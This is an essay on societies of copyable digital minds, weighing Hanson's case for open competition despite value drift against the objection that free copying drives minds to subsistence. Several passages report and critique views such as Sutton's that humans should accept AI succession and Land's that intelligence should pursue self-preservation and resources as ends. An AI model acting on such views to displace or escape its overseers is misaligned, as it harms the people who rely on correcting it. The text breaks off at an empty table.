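# Freedom, Competition and Value Drift among Digital Minds

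## What is the dispute about freedom and changing values?

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. No one has yet emulated a human brain, but economists and philosophers have argued since the 1990s about how a society of digital minds would work, because such minds would be software and so, unlike people, could copy themselves. If digital minds are free to copy themselves, trade and compete, their civilization will probably come to value different things from what people value now. Some writers think it should stay open and competitive anyway, because only an oppressive authority could prevent the change. Others reply that open competition would push nearly all of these minds down to an income that just covers their running costs, and that minds this poor would have little freedom left to protect.

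Most of the worked examples concern ems, short for emulations. This is the economist Robin Hanson's term for digital minds that engineers would make by scanning a particular human brain and simulating it closely enough that the simulation behaves as the original did.

### A lawyer who can copy herself

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines an upload, which he later called an em, who works as a contract lawyer and can be copied in a few minutes. The copy would have the same skills, memories and character but would otherwise start from scratch, while the original kept her job, spouse and paintings. The lawyer has no particular wish for more people like herself, but someone offers to pay for a copy. Hanson reasons that she would plausibly agree if the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living. If wages were well above that level, she might agree even if the copy had to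 start life in debt for its own hardware.

The same reasoning applies to each further copy, so she stops making copies only when the wage for contract law has fallen to the lowest she would accept for one. By then many lawyers who wanted higher pay have lost their work, although the world has more contract lawyers than ever, and a large fraction of them are copies of her.

Suppose a thousand em lawyers decline to copy themselves at the going wage and one accepts. If the number of her copies doubles every week, they will outnumber the other lawyers in ten weeks and make up about 99.9 per cent of the profession after twenty. A week is a reasonable guess, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, put the potential doubling time of such a population at days or less. In practice, growth would also depend on factories, lenders and clients. For comparison, Hanson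 mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States who averaged nine children per family for a century. At that rate, a couple would need four generations to have more than a thousand descendants.

This is selection, in which types that copy themselves or gain resources faster become a larger share of the population. In the example, the typical lawyer wants something different than she did twenty weeks earlier, though no individual lawyer changed her mind. Copying also passes on values more faithfully than parenthood does, since a copy starts with all of its original's convictions, while a child may reject its parents'. Hanson adds that investors would speed this up, because the best loan prospects are capable people who will work for very little.

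### Drift, lock-in and the unchosen future

Value drift is change over time in what a population or lineage cares about. The cause that matters most in this dispute is selection. Chance can also cause drift, as when a copying error alters a mind, but Bostrom thinks that error-correcting codes and repeated checks could make such errors negligible among digital minds. A third cause is reflection, in which a mind learns something, thinks again and comes to care about different things. These causes need separate treatment because a person can welcome one and dread another. Someone may hope that her descendants will reason their way to better values than hers, but that hope gives her no reason to be glad if selection leads the cheapest workers to outnumber everyone else.

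Value lock-in, the opposite of value drift, is an arrangement that fixes a civilization's guiding values for a very long time. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes how advanced AI systems might bring this about if they enforced the laws and made the important decisions. They would not age or die, they could store their goals with error correction, and their overseers could reset any system that strayed.

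Writers who discuss how to stop drift usually mention the singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. The definition covers a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and even a moral code that everyone follows because everyone else enforces it. A singleton would have the power to lock in people's values, but it could instead leave its citizens free to argue and change their minds.

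Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition between actors pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. He does not mean that such a future must be bad. A compromise that leaves every party a little dissatisfied does not qualify, because the parties chose it, and neither does a market that a government deliberately set up. The choice has to be made beforehand. In an interview for the podcast Hear This Idea, *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he grants that the inhabitants of an evolutionary future will probably think their world is reasonable. Their approval does not settle whether that future was chosen, because competition has shaped their minds.

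The last basic term is subsistence. For a digital mind, this means an income that just covers the hardware, energy and upkeep it needs to keep running, with nothing left over. It does not imply hunger or sickness.

### Four freedoms

"Freedom" has several meanings in this debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) recounts the legal philosopher Gerald MacCallum's 1967 proposal that every claim about freedom has three parts: someone who is free, an obstacle they are free from, and something they are free to do or become. Filling in these parts for the contract lawyer gives four freedoms.

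A digital mind may be free to copy itself, unless a law or licensing office prevents it. It may be free to change its own values, for instance by editing out its ambition, but someone who had undertaken to keep values fixed could block this. It may be free to refuse work or leave, though an owner or creditor could stop it. Finally, it may be free to live by values that do not pay, spending its afternoons on music or with friends. Even if no one forbids this, the mind may not earn enough to live this way. Bostrom calls such minds eudaemonic agents, which remain conscious and pursue things such as play, art and friendship for their own sake.

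These freedoms can conflict. A cap on copies takes away the freedom to copy but might keep wages high enough to leave time for music. An unrestricted market allows copying but might push wages too low to leave that time. A lock-in could guarantee free afternoons forever to minds whose values the founders liked, while forbidding anyone from coming to want something else. The freedom to copy oneself also depends on rules. Hanson warns that an upload who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of illicit copies tortured into slavery. Someone has to enforce an upload's control over her own copying, so even the most open society in this debate has police of some kind.

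### Formal and effective freedom

The distinction between formal and effective freedom applies to all four. Someone is formally free to do something if no rule or force forbids it, and effectively free if they also have the means to do it. An em earning only enough to subsist may be formally free to take a year off but unable to afford more than a day.

Philosophers disagree about whether people who lack means are less free or only less able to use their freedom. Isaiah Berlin, whose 1958 lecture set the terms of the modern discussion, wrote that if a man is too poor to use his legal rights, his liberty "is nothing to him, but it is not thereby annihilated". John Rawls likewise held that poverty affects the worth of liberty and not liberty itself. Both men wanted governments to relieve poverty, but denied that relieving it was a gain in freedom.

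G. A. Cohen, in *Freedom and Money*, took the opposite view without needing a broader definition of freedom. He opposed the argument that poverty does not reduce freedom, which rests on two premises. The first is that interference by other people reduces freedom, but lack of means does not. The second is that lacking money is a lack of means, not interference. Cohen accepted the first premise for the sake of argument and attacked the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a jacket in a shop. If I cannot pay for the jacket and try to take it anyway, the shopkeeper or the police will stop me, which is plainly interference by other people. In a market economy, money largely determines what other people will prevent someone from doing.

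The point also applies to ems, with the computer an em runs on in place of the shop. If the lawyer stops working, runs out of money and tries to keep running, the machine's owner will stop her. On Cohen's analysis, her poverty is therefore a lack of freedom even by the narrow standard that Berlin and Rawls accepted. She may still have some freedom, though. Cohen's argument shows that a poor person is not free to do many things that a rich person is free to do, but it leaves open how much freedom remains at subsistence and how much that freedom is worth.

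### The two arguments

With these terms the dispute reduces to two short arguments. The argument for openness runs:

1. If digital minds stay free to copy themselves and compete, selection will change what their civilization values, in directions that almost no one today would have chosen.
2. Only an authority able to control copying and competition everywhere could prevent this.
3. Such an authority would cost more, in freedom and in other things, than the change in values does.
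4. So the civilization should stay open and accept the change.

Hanson summarizes the argument in *On Evolved Values*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He sees no way to keep values from changing except to stop evolution or slow it drastically. That would take a strong civilization-wide government, which would risk slow decay, a danger he emphasizes more than oppression. He does not think the result would be worth it. Other defenders of openness, including accelerationists, who want technological and market competition sped up or left unrestrained, have their own reasons.

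The subsistence objection goes as follows:

1. Digital minds that are free to copy themselves will do so until most of them earn only subsistence.
2. A mind at subsistence keeps its formal freedom and loses nearly all of its effective freedom.
3. Openness was worth its price for the sake of freedom, and formal freedom alone is not worth that price.
4. So a civilization that accepts the change in values in order to stay free gets nothing for it.

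Most of the material for the opening premise comes from Bostrom, but he fears that valuable lives will disappear. He would call the outcome a disaster even if eudaemonic agents survived with an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. The objection about freedom combines his forecast with the claim about means that Cohen defended.

The objection challenges only how the argument for openness weighs the downsides, so a person could accept all of it and still think the authority a bad idea. It is strongest against people who defend openness for the sake of freedom, and much weaker against Hanson, who is worried about rot.

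Writers disagree about whether only a controlling authority could stop the drift. Bostrom thinks so, arguing that only a singleton could steer evolution. Assadi thinks strong coordination between separate powers might also work, or defensive technology so good that a community could ignore its competitors.

### One economic model, two verdicts

The two camps disagree little about what would happen. Bostrom refers his readers to Hanson's 1994 essay for the economics of uploading, and Assadi cites both men. One of Hanson's critics reported at Econlib, an economics site, that a conversation with him had ended in near-complete agreement that the few remaining humans could go on consuming well above subsistence, while the far more numerous intelligent machines would earn only enough to subsist. The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing Hanson's book about ems at Econlib (2016), rejected much of its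 detail, but he predicted stronger selection than Hanson did. He objected that if employers copy only a hand-picked few, they will pick humble workaholics with hardly any personal life.

This agreement deserves only limited weight, because it comes from several people reasoning from one model that no one has been able to test. A flaw in that model would damage both arguments. For now, the two sides mostly disagree about how to judge an outcome they both expect.

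### Four ways to answer the subsistence objection

A defender of openness can deny that wages would fall to subsistence. Hanson himself allows that copying would stop before then if no capable mind thought a copy worth making at the prevailing wage. He doubts this would happen, because a few minds willing to copy themselves at lower wages would be enough to keep wages falling. He also expects minds that own capital and decline to copy themselves to stay rich, though they would be a shrinking share of the population.

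Another answer accepts that digital minds would live at subsistence but denies that this would destroy their freedom. Berlin's distinction offers one argument for this, and history offers another. In a passage that Caplan quotes in a 2016 Econlib post, Hanson notes that almost all animals, and almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, in effect earned near-subsistence wages. Hanson meant this as reassurance, and Caplan thought it backfired, but it does challenge the objection that subsistence destroys freedom. If subsistence leaves no freedom worth protecting, then most people who ever lived had no such freedom, and few historians of peasant revolts or religious dissent would say so. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a landlord could not stop a peasant's thoughts, whereas someone could stop a digital mind's by switching off a machine.

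One can also concede that openness does not keep minds free and defend it on other grounds. Hanson's 1994 essay contains the elements of such a defense. On his account, total wealth rises, and the copies consider their lives worth living even when those lives are hard. The originals have shown by their choices that they prefer many poorer copies to one richer self, much as parents accept the expense of children.

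The remaining answer is that enforcement would destroy more freedom than poverty does. Someone who gives this answer can grant that minds at subsistence are barely free and still prefer their condition to life under an authority strong enough to prevent it. Such an authority would have to find hidden copies too, since Hanson expects that people would copy themselves covertly, perhaps with the help of cryptography. Bostrom favours a singleton of the right kind, but concedes that if one turns bad, a whole civilization turns bad, with no neighbouring state to overtake it or take in its emigrants. The strength of this answer depends on the kind of authority, and Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes both a democratic republic and a dictatorship.

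## Why would anyone let their descendants' values change?

Hanson accepts the change in values but doesn't look forward to it. He predicts that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will want more descendants directly, as a conscious goal. He calls this "one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions I know" in the Overcoming Bias post where he goes on to reject a civilization-wide government.

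### Wanting descendants as such

Most people today do not aim to have as many descendants as possible. They want sex, respect, company and children of their own to raise. These wants led their ancestors to leave many descendants, but conditions have since changed and the wants have not adapted. Bostrom observes that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would probably do best to donate all the sperm he could to sperm banks, yet hardly anyone does this.

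Hanson's argument starts from that gap. A mind with a jumble of inherited desires does well only where those desires happen to produce descendants. A mind that simply wanted descendants could work out how to produce them in any new environment. Its advantage grows as the world becomes more varied and changeable, so selection should favour minds whose goal is simple and explicit. The contract lawyer who agreed to copy herself had no particular wish for more people like her. A rival who did have that wish would change professions when contract law stopped paying, take on debts that the first lawyer would refuse, and edit out her love of the theatre if it lost her a client. Her copies would eventually outnumber the first lawyer's.

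Hanson expects this whether descendants are biological or artificial, and under most kinds of government. If mobs punish anyone who breaks their norms, selection favours people who are good at pleasing mobs. If a democratic world government decides who may reproduce, selection favours people who are good at influencing it. Under an autocrat, selection favours those who can win the autocrat's approval. The behaviour differs in each case, but it always serves the same end.

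He also warns against a common mistake about winning, which is to assume that changing the world in some way means your influence is spreading. If a person gets the world to wear more purple, but this does nothing to spread her other habits, including her habit of promoting purple, people like her will become rarer and the fashion will fade. Similarly, someone who spends his resources on a bridge for everyone, and leaves fewer successors as a result, makes bridge-builders scarcer. Hanson doesn't tell him to stop, but says that anyone content to live by the values he already has must accept that tendencies like his will be a declining share of the future.

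All of this is theory, and Hanson does not say how much evolution would be enough. Bostrom, who described the same pressure in 2004, thought it could produce a direct preference for reproductive success, but also an instinctive aversion to birth control or a culture that prized large families. Hanson conceded, in a note he added to the post later that day, that there may be stable conditions in which maximizing descendants also maximizes something else people care about, but he doubted that anyone could maintain those conditions for long.

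### What earlier generations put up with

Hanson's best-known remark on the subject is that it is "ok (if not ideal)" for later generations to move away from our values, just as we have moved away from those of earlier ones. Vladimir Nesov quoted and attacked this remark in *Value Deathism*, a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong.

Hanson gives a fuller version of this argument in *AI is Acceleration*. Throughout history, he writes, descendants have grown more capable than their still-living ancestors and have eventually won most conflicts with them. They have also changed their priorities, norms and values, even when their ancestors disapproved, and the ancestors have typically made great sacrifices for them anyway. Longer lives and faster cultural change have widened the range of conflicting values among people alive at the same time, but the pattern has held. He expects it to continue with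 AI systems, which he counts as descendants. To prevent it, ancestors would need powers over their descendants that no generation has had before.

This last point bears on freedom. A grandmother in 1900 could scold her grandchildren or cut them out of her will, but she could not decide what their great-grandchildren would care about. A founding generation that locked in the values of digital minds would have that power over its descendants, and Hanson accepts modest drift from competition partly because he refuses to take it. He does have preferences about his descendants' values, but within the range of outcomes he thinks plausible, he doesn't feel enough at risk to gamble on trying to prevent the drift.

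### Law in place of shared values

If descendants will want different things, people alive now still need some way to live alongside them. In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson (2009) reports asking his law and economics students what sort of future robots they would want. Most wanted weak ones: short, stupid, short-lived, easily killed and without independent values. The two dozen experts at a workshop he attended would accept very capable robots, but mostly agreed that it was very important for the robots to have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had overlooked the main issue.

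Hanson asks the reader to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. A sensible person would look for people they already knew, cheap goods, demand for their skills, and protection from theft and violence. They would not choose a nation because its people were short and sickly, or because of its answers to a values survey. Someone choosing a place to retire would care less about demand for their skills and just as much about everything else. Hanson thinks humans will be like that retiree once robots are vastly more capable than they are. Humans will have little to offer, so it will matter most that the robots respect their property. If the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with humans, he thinks humans could enjoy a long and prosperous retirement, however strange the world becomes.

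He applied the same reasoning to ems in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, arguing that the best way to keep the peace with them would be to let them live, work, lend and sell through the same institutions as everyone else. He thought it would be unwise to tax them especially heavily or treat them as property. He granted that a majority can always agree to break the law and enslave or exterminate a small group, and pointed out that people could do this to retirees today.

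A reply to Hanson on LessWrong, *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, considers why they don't. The arrangement is safe as long as the majority, weighted by power, stays committed to the law. That commitment should last into an age of robots if it comes from features that any institution or agent would share. It may not last if it depends on human traits such as empathy or conformism, in which case the values Hanson wanted to set aside would matter.

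Hanson's own prediction about evolved values makes the difficulty worse. He expects selection under a world government to favour those who gain influence over it, and they could use that influence to change property law. Bostrom similarly argues that robbery could take the form of a coup or of getting governments to pass unfairly favourable legislation. One of Hanson's readers added that any shared law would need effective ways to prevent centralized power.

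The analogy is also about a narrower question than the one that divides Hanson from Bostrom. It concerns whether a retiree will be safe and comfortable. She may also care whether anyone in her adopted country will play music after she dies, and a secure pension does not guarantee that. The analogy also does not cover a newly made copy who starts life in debt for her own hardware, since she has no property for the law to protect.

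### Change without selection

In recent years Hanson has become much more worried about changing values, though his worry is nearly the reverse of Bostrom's. He calls the problem cultural drift, a kind of value drift in which selection has become too weak to correct a culture's values, so chance, fashion and activism change them instead.

In *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift*, posted in October 2026, Hanson argues that cultures evolve much as species do, and that to stay adapted they need variation, selection and surroundings that do not change too fast. A few centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, most of which faced frequent wars, pandemics and famines. These have since merged into a hundred or so national cultures and then into a few world cultures, which are so rich and peaceful that they almost never die. The world economy, which used to take a thousand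 years to double, now doubles every twenty.

Hanson thinks features that can vary on a small scale are doing fine. Companies differ from one another and the bad ones fail, so corporate cultures keep adapting. Basic values are harder to vary locally because cultures punish people who deviate from their morals. His clearest example of the resulting decay is falling fertility. By his figures, births peaked in 2016 and the world's population will start to shrink in about thirty years, after which innovation will nearly stop. Meanwhile, the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) are doubling every twenty years. Hanson says early Christians kept up this rate for three centuries, which would be fifteen doublings, enough to multiply a group more than thirty thousand times. The lawyer whose copies double every week would grow as much in fifteen weeks.

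One of his readers offered the analogy of an island species that learns to make its own food, water and shelter. Populations that had adapted to different parts of the island blend together, and because life is now easy, most further change in the species is accidental. Nothing seems wrong until a long drought or a new predator exposes a weakness that every member now shares.

Another reader questioned the word "adaptive". If an adaptive culture is one that propagates itself, then the peasant cultures were not adaptive, because modern culture replaced them. Hanson could reasonably answer that a trait such as low fertility may spread for two centuries and still shrink the population that carries it. But that answer turns the thesis into a forecast, which so far is supported mainly by a single trend.

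This work strengthens Hanson's case against a controlling authority. If values decay wherever a large culture escapes competition, then a government that ended competition for good would produce the worst decay. The work also gives him a new reason to welcome a competitive economy of digital minds. In *The End Of Culture*, he blames cultural drift mainly on capitalism, which changed the parts of life it controlled so quickly that the other parts couldn't keep up. One cure he recommends is to let capitalism run everything, which would bring about the selection that Bostrom fears. Capitalism already runs most of the AI world, so he suggests that drift might end soon after AIs replace humans wholesale in the economy.

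But it also makes his earlier remark about ancestors much less reassuring. He used to cite the gap between our values and theirs as a reason not to worry about the next one. He now thinks much of the recent change was a mistake, and he proposes the slogan "Change Hows, Not Whys", meaning that people should experiment freely with means but be conservative about basic goals. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay on his thesis, quotes him saying he feels "betrayed and adrift" about his own culture.

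He also no longer recommends leaving evolution to run by itself. In *Skinner, Stewart, Wilson on Deliberate Culture*, another post from October 2026, he suggests that it might be better to evolve deliberately than to revive blind evolution. *The End Of Culture* describes how this might work. People would first have to learn to manage cultures, perhaps by practising on companies. They would then need governments that can reliably achieve the goals they are given. Finally, most people would have to come to value adaptation, which he thinks is the hardest part. A small group might use speculative markets to estimate how well it will do in the long run, rewarding its leaders when the estimate rose and firing them when it fell. *Cultural Scope*, a later post, adds a milder proposal to let shared culture govern fewer parts of life so that more of them can vary locally.

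Hanson and Bostrom both want to steer evolution now. Bostrom would change the conditions of success so that the kinds of mind he values succeed, while Hanson would mostly change what people value so that they succeed under the conditions they face. Hanson leaves room for other goods, such as democracy, gender equality and open intellectual inquiry, but he says people who want these to last must mix them into adaptive cultures, because only those cultures last.

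His current position therefore doesn't suit people who defend openness for the sake of freedom. He trusts selection but distrusts chance. He is also wary of reflection, since his complaint about activists who change morals would apply to many who reasoned carefully first. He also agrees with the psychologist B. F. Skinner that commitments to freedom and dignity might limit the gains from deliberate evolution. The older argument about unprecedented power over descendants better supports a case based on freedom, and it doesn't depend on the thesis about drift.

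### What do the accelerationists want to set free?

Accelerationists often sound like defenders of liberty because they oppose regulation. But they differ widely in what they want to liberate, and some say little about the freedom of individual minds.

The philosopher Nick Land cares about intelligence itself. In *Against Orthogonality*, a blog post from 2013, he attacks what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so that a brilliant mind might care only about making paperclips. Land agrees with the thesis's defenders that almost any goal gives a mind reason to preserve itself, acquire resources and become more capable. He then claims that these drives are the only real purposes, because every final goal in nature is an overgrown version of something that began as a means. He argues that a mind that uses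 its intelligence to improve its intelligence will outcompete a mind that serves anything else, so competition will select for the growth of intelligence as an end.

The historical claim is plausible, but it doesn't fully support Land's conclusion. Even if the love of music began as a means to something else, it is still a final goal for the person who has it, and a very intelligent person can have it. Land's argument supports a claim about which goals last under competition, and Hanson and Bostrom would largely agree with that claim. The disagreement is about whether that outcome is good. Land compares inherited instincts to slavery, so his view includes a kind of freedom, but that freedom belongs to intelligence as a process rather than to individual minds. For example, a lawyer who loses her place to rivals because she spends her evenings at the theatre does not become freer.

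Effective accelerationism (e/acc) took a similar line in its founding document, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), by the pseudonymous writers Beff Jezos (later identified as the physicist Guillaume Verdon) and Bayeslord. They argue that thermodynamics favours systems that get better at capturing and using energy, such as life and civilization, and that people should side with this tendency. They profess no particular loyalty to biological life. Their goal is growth, and they value markets because they think markets serve it well.

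It's hard to see how a physical tendency could give anyone a reason to help it along. A law of nature would operate without help, and if the tendency does need help, the people who give it are making a choice that they must defend on other grounds. Nor can the capture and use of energy be what makes a future good, since a forest fire also releases energy very quickly.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen defends markets as good for people. He follows the economist Friedrich Hayek in arguing that no central planner could gather the knowledge scattered among buyers and sellers. He admits that machines take some choices out of people's hands, but thinks material abundance more than makes up for this by freeing people to live as they like. This is a claim about effective freedom, so it is open to the subsistence objection. If free copying leaves most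 minds at subsistence, they never receive the abundance that was supposed to make them free. Andreessen also insists that the machines work for us, so the manifesto is of little help to someone deciding whether to accept successors with different values.

Marc Andreessen opposes slowing AI down for any reason. John Q (2026), in *The red flag (not that one)*, quotes his line "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and examines his comparison of AI's critics to the "red flag" laws, which made a man with a flag walk ahead of motor vehicles in nineteenth-century Britain. Parliament passed these laws for steam traction engines, which might frighten horses, and dropped the flag in 1878, before anyone had built a petrol car. Britain abolished its speed limits in 1931, and in 1934 cars killed more than 7,000 people, about 70 per cent of them pedestrians and cyclists. The next year the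 government introduced and enforced a 30 mph limit in built-up areas, and deaths fell by more than 10 per cent within a year, while cars continued to spread. It is much harder to say whether a limit on copying minds could work as well, but this history is evidence against the idea that slowing a technology always causes deaths.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, comes closest to defending the freedom of individual minds. In his talks he contrasts central control with decentralized cooperation, in which agents with different goals can gain by trading and working together. He credits such cooperation with humanity's greatest successes. He finds calls for central control of AI's goals uncomfortably similar to calls for central control of people, and thinks both draw on fear of outsiders. If digital minds are persons, his argument supports their freedom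 to have their own goals.

Sutton's argument resembles Hanson's about law and has the same weakness. Parties cooperate when each has something the others want, so people whose labour has become worthless need some other protection. Sutton also believes that AI will succeed humanity, and said in his 2023 talk *AI Succession* that we should prepare for this and not resist it. This belief is in tension with his argument for cooperation. Cooperation is attractive because agents with different goals can all keep pursuing them, whereas succession means that some of them eventually lose control of the future.

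### From "fitter" to "better"

Land and the e/acc writers, unlike the others, need the premise that whatever wins the competition deserves to win. Bostrom thinks few people would openly endorse this but suspects that many hold something like it, perhaps as deference to the natural order. He argues against it by imagining a doomsday plague that kills every mammal. The plague would have proven fitter than the mammals, but its victory would not be good.

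Few people would say that a planet where only a hardy microbe can live is better than ours, even if the microbe flourished there for a billion years. A defender might object that the plague wasn't fit in the long run, since a pathogen with no hosts left soon dies out, but that objection doesn't apply to the microbe.

A better defence is that the example is unfair to digital minds, who can think and might enjoy their lives. This is true, but it gives up the premise that fitness itself makes successors valuable. They would be valuable because they think or enjoy things, and fitness would matter only if competition reliably preserved those qualities. Bostrom also notes that laws and social institutions partly determine which types are fit. A type that thrives under one tax code may fail under another, so its success can hardly be a natural measure of its worth.

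Hanson appeals to competition's record rather than arguing that winners deserve to win. Competition has governed life on Earth for four billion years and creatures with brains for at least half a billion, and he thinks those creatures' lives have on average been worth living. In an exchange in *What is human morals and metamorals?*, he asks the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky whether the universe was terribly lucky to produce human-like values, or whether good values only become unlikely in the stage after ours. Yudkowsky answers that when we call evolution's path fortunate, we are judging it by the values it gave us.

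Bostrom discounts the record for a different reason. Suppose that on 99.9 per cent of planets with life, life dies out before anyone is intelligent enough to think about its prospects. Observers on the remaining planets would still look back on a long history of progress, so our own history is no evidence that progress is likely. I doubt this fully answers Hanson's point, because it explains why observers find that their ancestors survived but not why those ancestors' lives were good, if they were. Still, the creatures in Hanson's record could not copy themselves in minutes, so the record is weak evidence about competition among minds that can.

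### Which successors count as descendants?

Much of Hanson's case depends on the word "descendant". He says evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them but indulgent toward their descendants, even very different ones. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he uses the word literally, in the sense of the general theory of selection. A descendant is a later thing that resembles an earlier one, exists because of it, and tends to produce further things of the same kind. Children and a novelist's imitators qualify. So do pebbles that someone kicks down a hill, though they share almost nothing with the person who kicked them and soon stop rolling. He thinks the descendants most worth indulging inherit many of our features, need our support, do little harm to other descendants and seem likely to spread widely. He believes advanced AIs will do well on these criteria because they inherit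 our culture.

Readers replied that people love particular human beings and feel attached to humanity because of what humans share, and that broadening a definition to include machines does not extend that attachment to them. Hanson's claim that evolved creatures indulge their descendants also describes a habit, which may give no reason to extend it. His criteria can conflict too. If selection removes a lineage's love of music because music slows its growth, the lineage becomes more likely to spread but inherits less from us.

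James Hughes has spent years defending human enhancement against the bioethicist Nick Agar, who feared that enhanced people would become an alien overclass. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, Hughes (2026) still favours gradual, democratic enhancement, but he thinks Agar's argument succeeds against machine minds, because nothing obliges people to create beings that will replace or govern them. Ems don't fit neatly into either category. The first em would have a particular person's memories and convictions, which makes her a closer heir than any child. But after generations of editing for productivity, her ten-thousandth successor might be as alien as anything Hughes fears.

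Hanson answers this sort of suspicion in *Beware Othering AIs* (September 2026). He says that people have often called outsiders barbarians who would kill them if set free, and that defenders of American slavery said this about slaves. He thinks AIs can learn to join civilization as children do. One reader objected that children cannot become unimaginably smarter than their parents.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds parts of Hanson's critique implausible but thinks it identifies a real problem for those who demand exactly the right values. Yudkowsky has argued that a future optimized for slightly wrong values could lose nearly everything worthwhile. Carlsmith asks why this would apply only to machines. Some of his friends would be content with a life of perfect simulated experiences, which Yudkowsky regards as a disaster. If small differences are fatal, these friends are as dangerous as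 the machines, and so is a person's own future self, whose values may shift slightly after reading a book or falling in love. Only one's present self would be safe to put in charge. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks many humans with power over the future would do far better than a paperclip maximizer. Critics of openness therefore can't demand identical values and have to say how much difference is too much.

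### Past drift and future drift

Nesov's title likens Hanson's attitude to "deathism", Nesov's word for the belief that death is good. He argues that people who think death is unavoidable tend to persuade themselves that it is desirable, although these are separate claims. He suspects that people do the same with changing values. If future agents have different values, they will not shape the future according to ours, so by our standards it will be worse than it could have been. This is true whether the change is sudden or gradual, though a gradual change is easier to excuse.

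One commenter argued that anyone who cares that much about preserving their own values will accept a larger risk of destroying all life for a better chance of preserving them. If every intelligent species reasoned this way, the commenter thought, life in the universe would be doomed. This is a serious objection to desperate measures against drift, and Hanson makes a similar one. It shows that some ways of preventing drift are worse than the drift, but not that drift is harmless.

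Others defended past changes on their merits. One pointed out that earlier generations disapproved of lending money at interest, and argued that they would have changed their minds if they had seen how useful loans are in a modern economy. On this view, our values improved because we learned something. Another replied that even if values had changed at random, they would seem in hindsight to have moved steadily toward our own. Both can be right about different cases, and we can tell which cases are which by asking whether the ancestors would have agreed with the change once they knew the facts.

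Hanson can fairly argue from precedent that most of us are glad our ancestors did not get to fix our values, and that we would look inconsistent if we tried to fix our descendants'. But we are judging by our own standards, and our ancestors might have been right to regret the change by theirs. Being glad of past changes also doesn't oblige us to approve every later one in advance, just as being glad to have moved house once doesn't commit someone to moving anywhere else. The size and cause of a change both matter. People stopped condemning interest partly because they came to understand what loans could do, whereas the lawyers who love the theatre will not have learned any reason to stop loving it when their rivals' copies crowd them out.

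## Would free copying push digital minds down to subsistence?

The lawyers who love the theatre lose their work to others who will do it for less. How much less depends on the cost of making and running a copy. Hanson predicts that pay will fall to little more than that cost, and the subsistence objection starts from his prediction.

The reasoning goes back to Thomas Malthus, the English political economist who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when a population can grow faster than the output it lives on. Wages in rich countries have risen for two centuries, which gives people there reason to doubt him. Caplan, writing on Econlib, calls the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans but thinks it will finally work for minds that people can copy like software.

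### What sets a copy's wage

When a firm wants one more contract lawyer, someone can rent a computer and start another copy of a lawyer who already knows the work. Copying continues as long as the wage exceeds the cost of doing this, whether the profit goes to the lawyer herself, a lender or an owner.

In io9's interview *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson said the wage falls to the sum of the hardware cost for one em brain, the cost of training an em for the job divided by the number of trained copies, and the extra payoff needed to get two productive ems to compete for that kind of work.

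wage = hardware + (training ÷ copies) + payoff for competing

The middle term shrinks as the number of copies grows. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that training a contract lawyer costs as much as running a mind for 10,000 days, and that each copy then works for 1,000 days. A single copy would have to earn eleven times her running costs to break even. With ten copies, each would have to earn twice her running costs. With ten thousand, training would add only 0.1% to each copy's running costs.

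The last term is there because a rival must pay for her own training before she earns anything. If she and the established lawyer then cut their prices to the cost of hardware, neither recovers the cost of training. She may foresee this and stay out, so the wage must stay high enough to attract at least one competitor. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, guesses that almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time engineers have scanned a thousand people to compete for jobs and found a thousand useful tweaks to their minds. His "subsistence" is therefore a range, and an em at the top would earn several times what she needs.

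Clever or healthy workers earn more today partly because they are scarce, and copying would end that scarcity. Apart from training costs, an em lawyer and an em janitor would earn about the same. Firms that now hire few lawyers because lawyers are expensive would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

The hardware term can also be lower than it looks. An em who works for eight hours and rests for sixteen needs a computer all day, while a copy who works for eight hours and then ends needs only a third as much hardware per hour of work. Hanson expects most workers to be short-lived copies of this kind, though they lose whatever they learned on the job. Ems who continue from day to day have to compete with these copies, whose pay doesn't need to cover hardware for rest.

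In a comment thread on Overcoming Bias, one reader argued that Hanson was still too generous and that competition would push an em's wages down to the cost of running her. Computing time would be auctioned whenever it came free, and the most productive em would bid everything she could earn, because otherwise she would stop running. If she earned a cent more than her computer cost, a copy of her would do the job for a cent less. Hanson replied that copies would not be free to make that offer. An em's clan, the group of all copies of one original human, would pay for her training and take a fraction of her wages in return, so she could not accept a wage that covered only her running costs. Clans that allowed this would go bankrupt. The reader asked why an em would honour such a contract when the alternative was death, since one copy who escaped and undercut the others would force wages down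 to running costs for all of them.

Hanson is right that nobody will pay for training unless they can recover the cost, but this shows only that employers will pay more than the price of hardware. The difference goes to the clan, and the worker benefits only if the clan spends it on her. Hanson calculated that the best worker in a field might earn enough for about an extra hour of leisure a day. When another reader pressed him, he agreed that the clan could spend the money on something else.

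### How fast a surplus disappears

Suppose a thousand ems each earn a hundred times their running costs. The economy doubles every four weeks, which is close to Hanson's estimate for an em economy, and the number of ems doubles every week. After four weeks, sixteen times as many ems share twice as much income, so income per em has fallen to an eighth of what it was. The table gives income in units of one em's running costs.

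| Week | Ems | Total income | Income per em | Share of income that running costs take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
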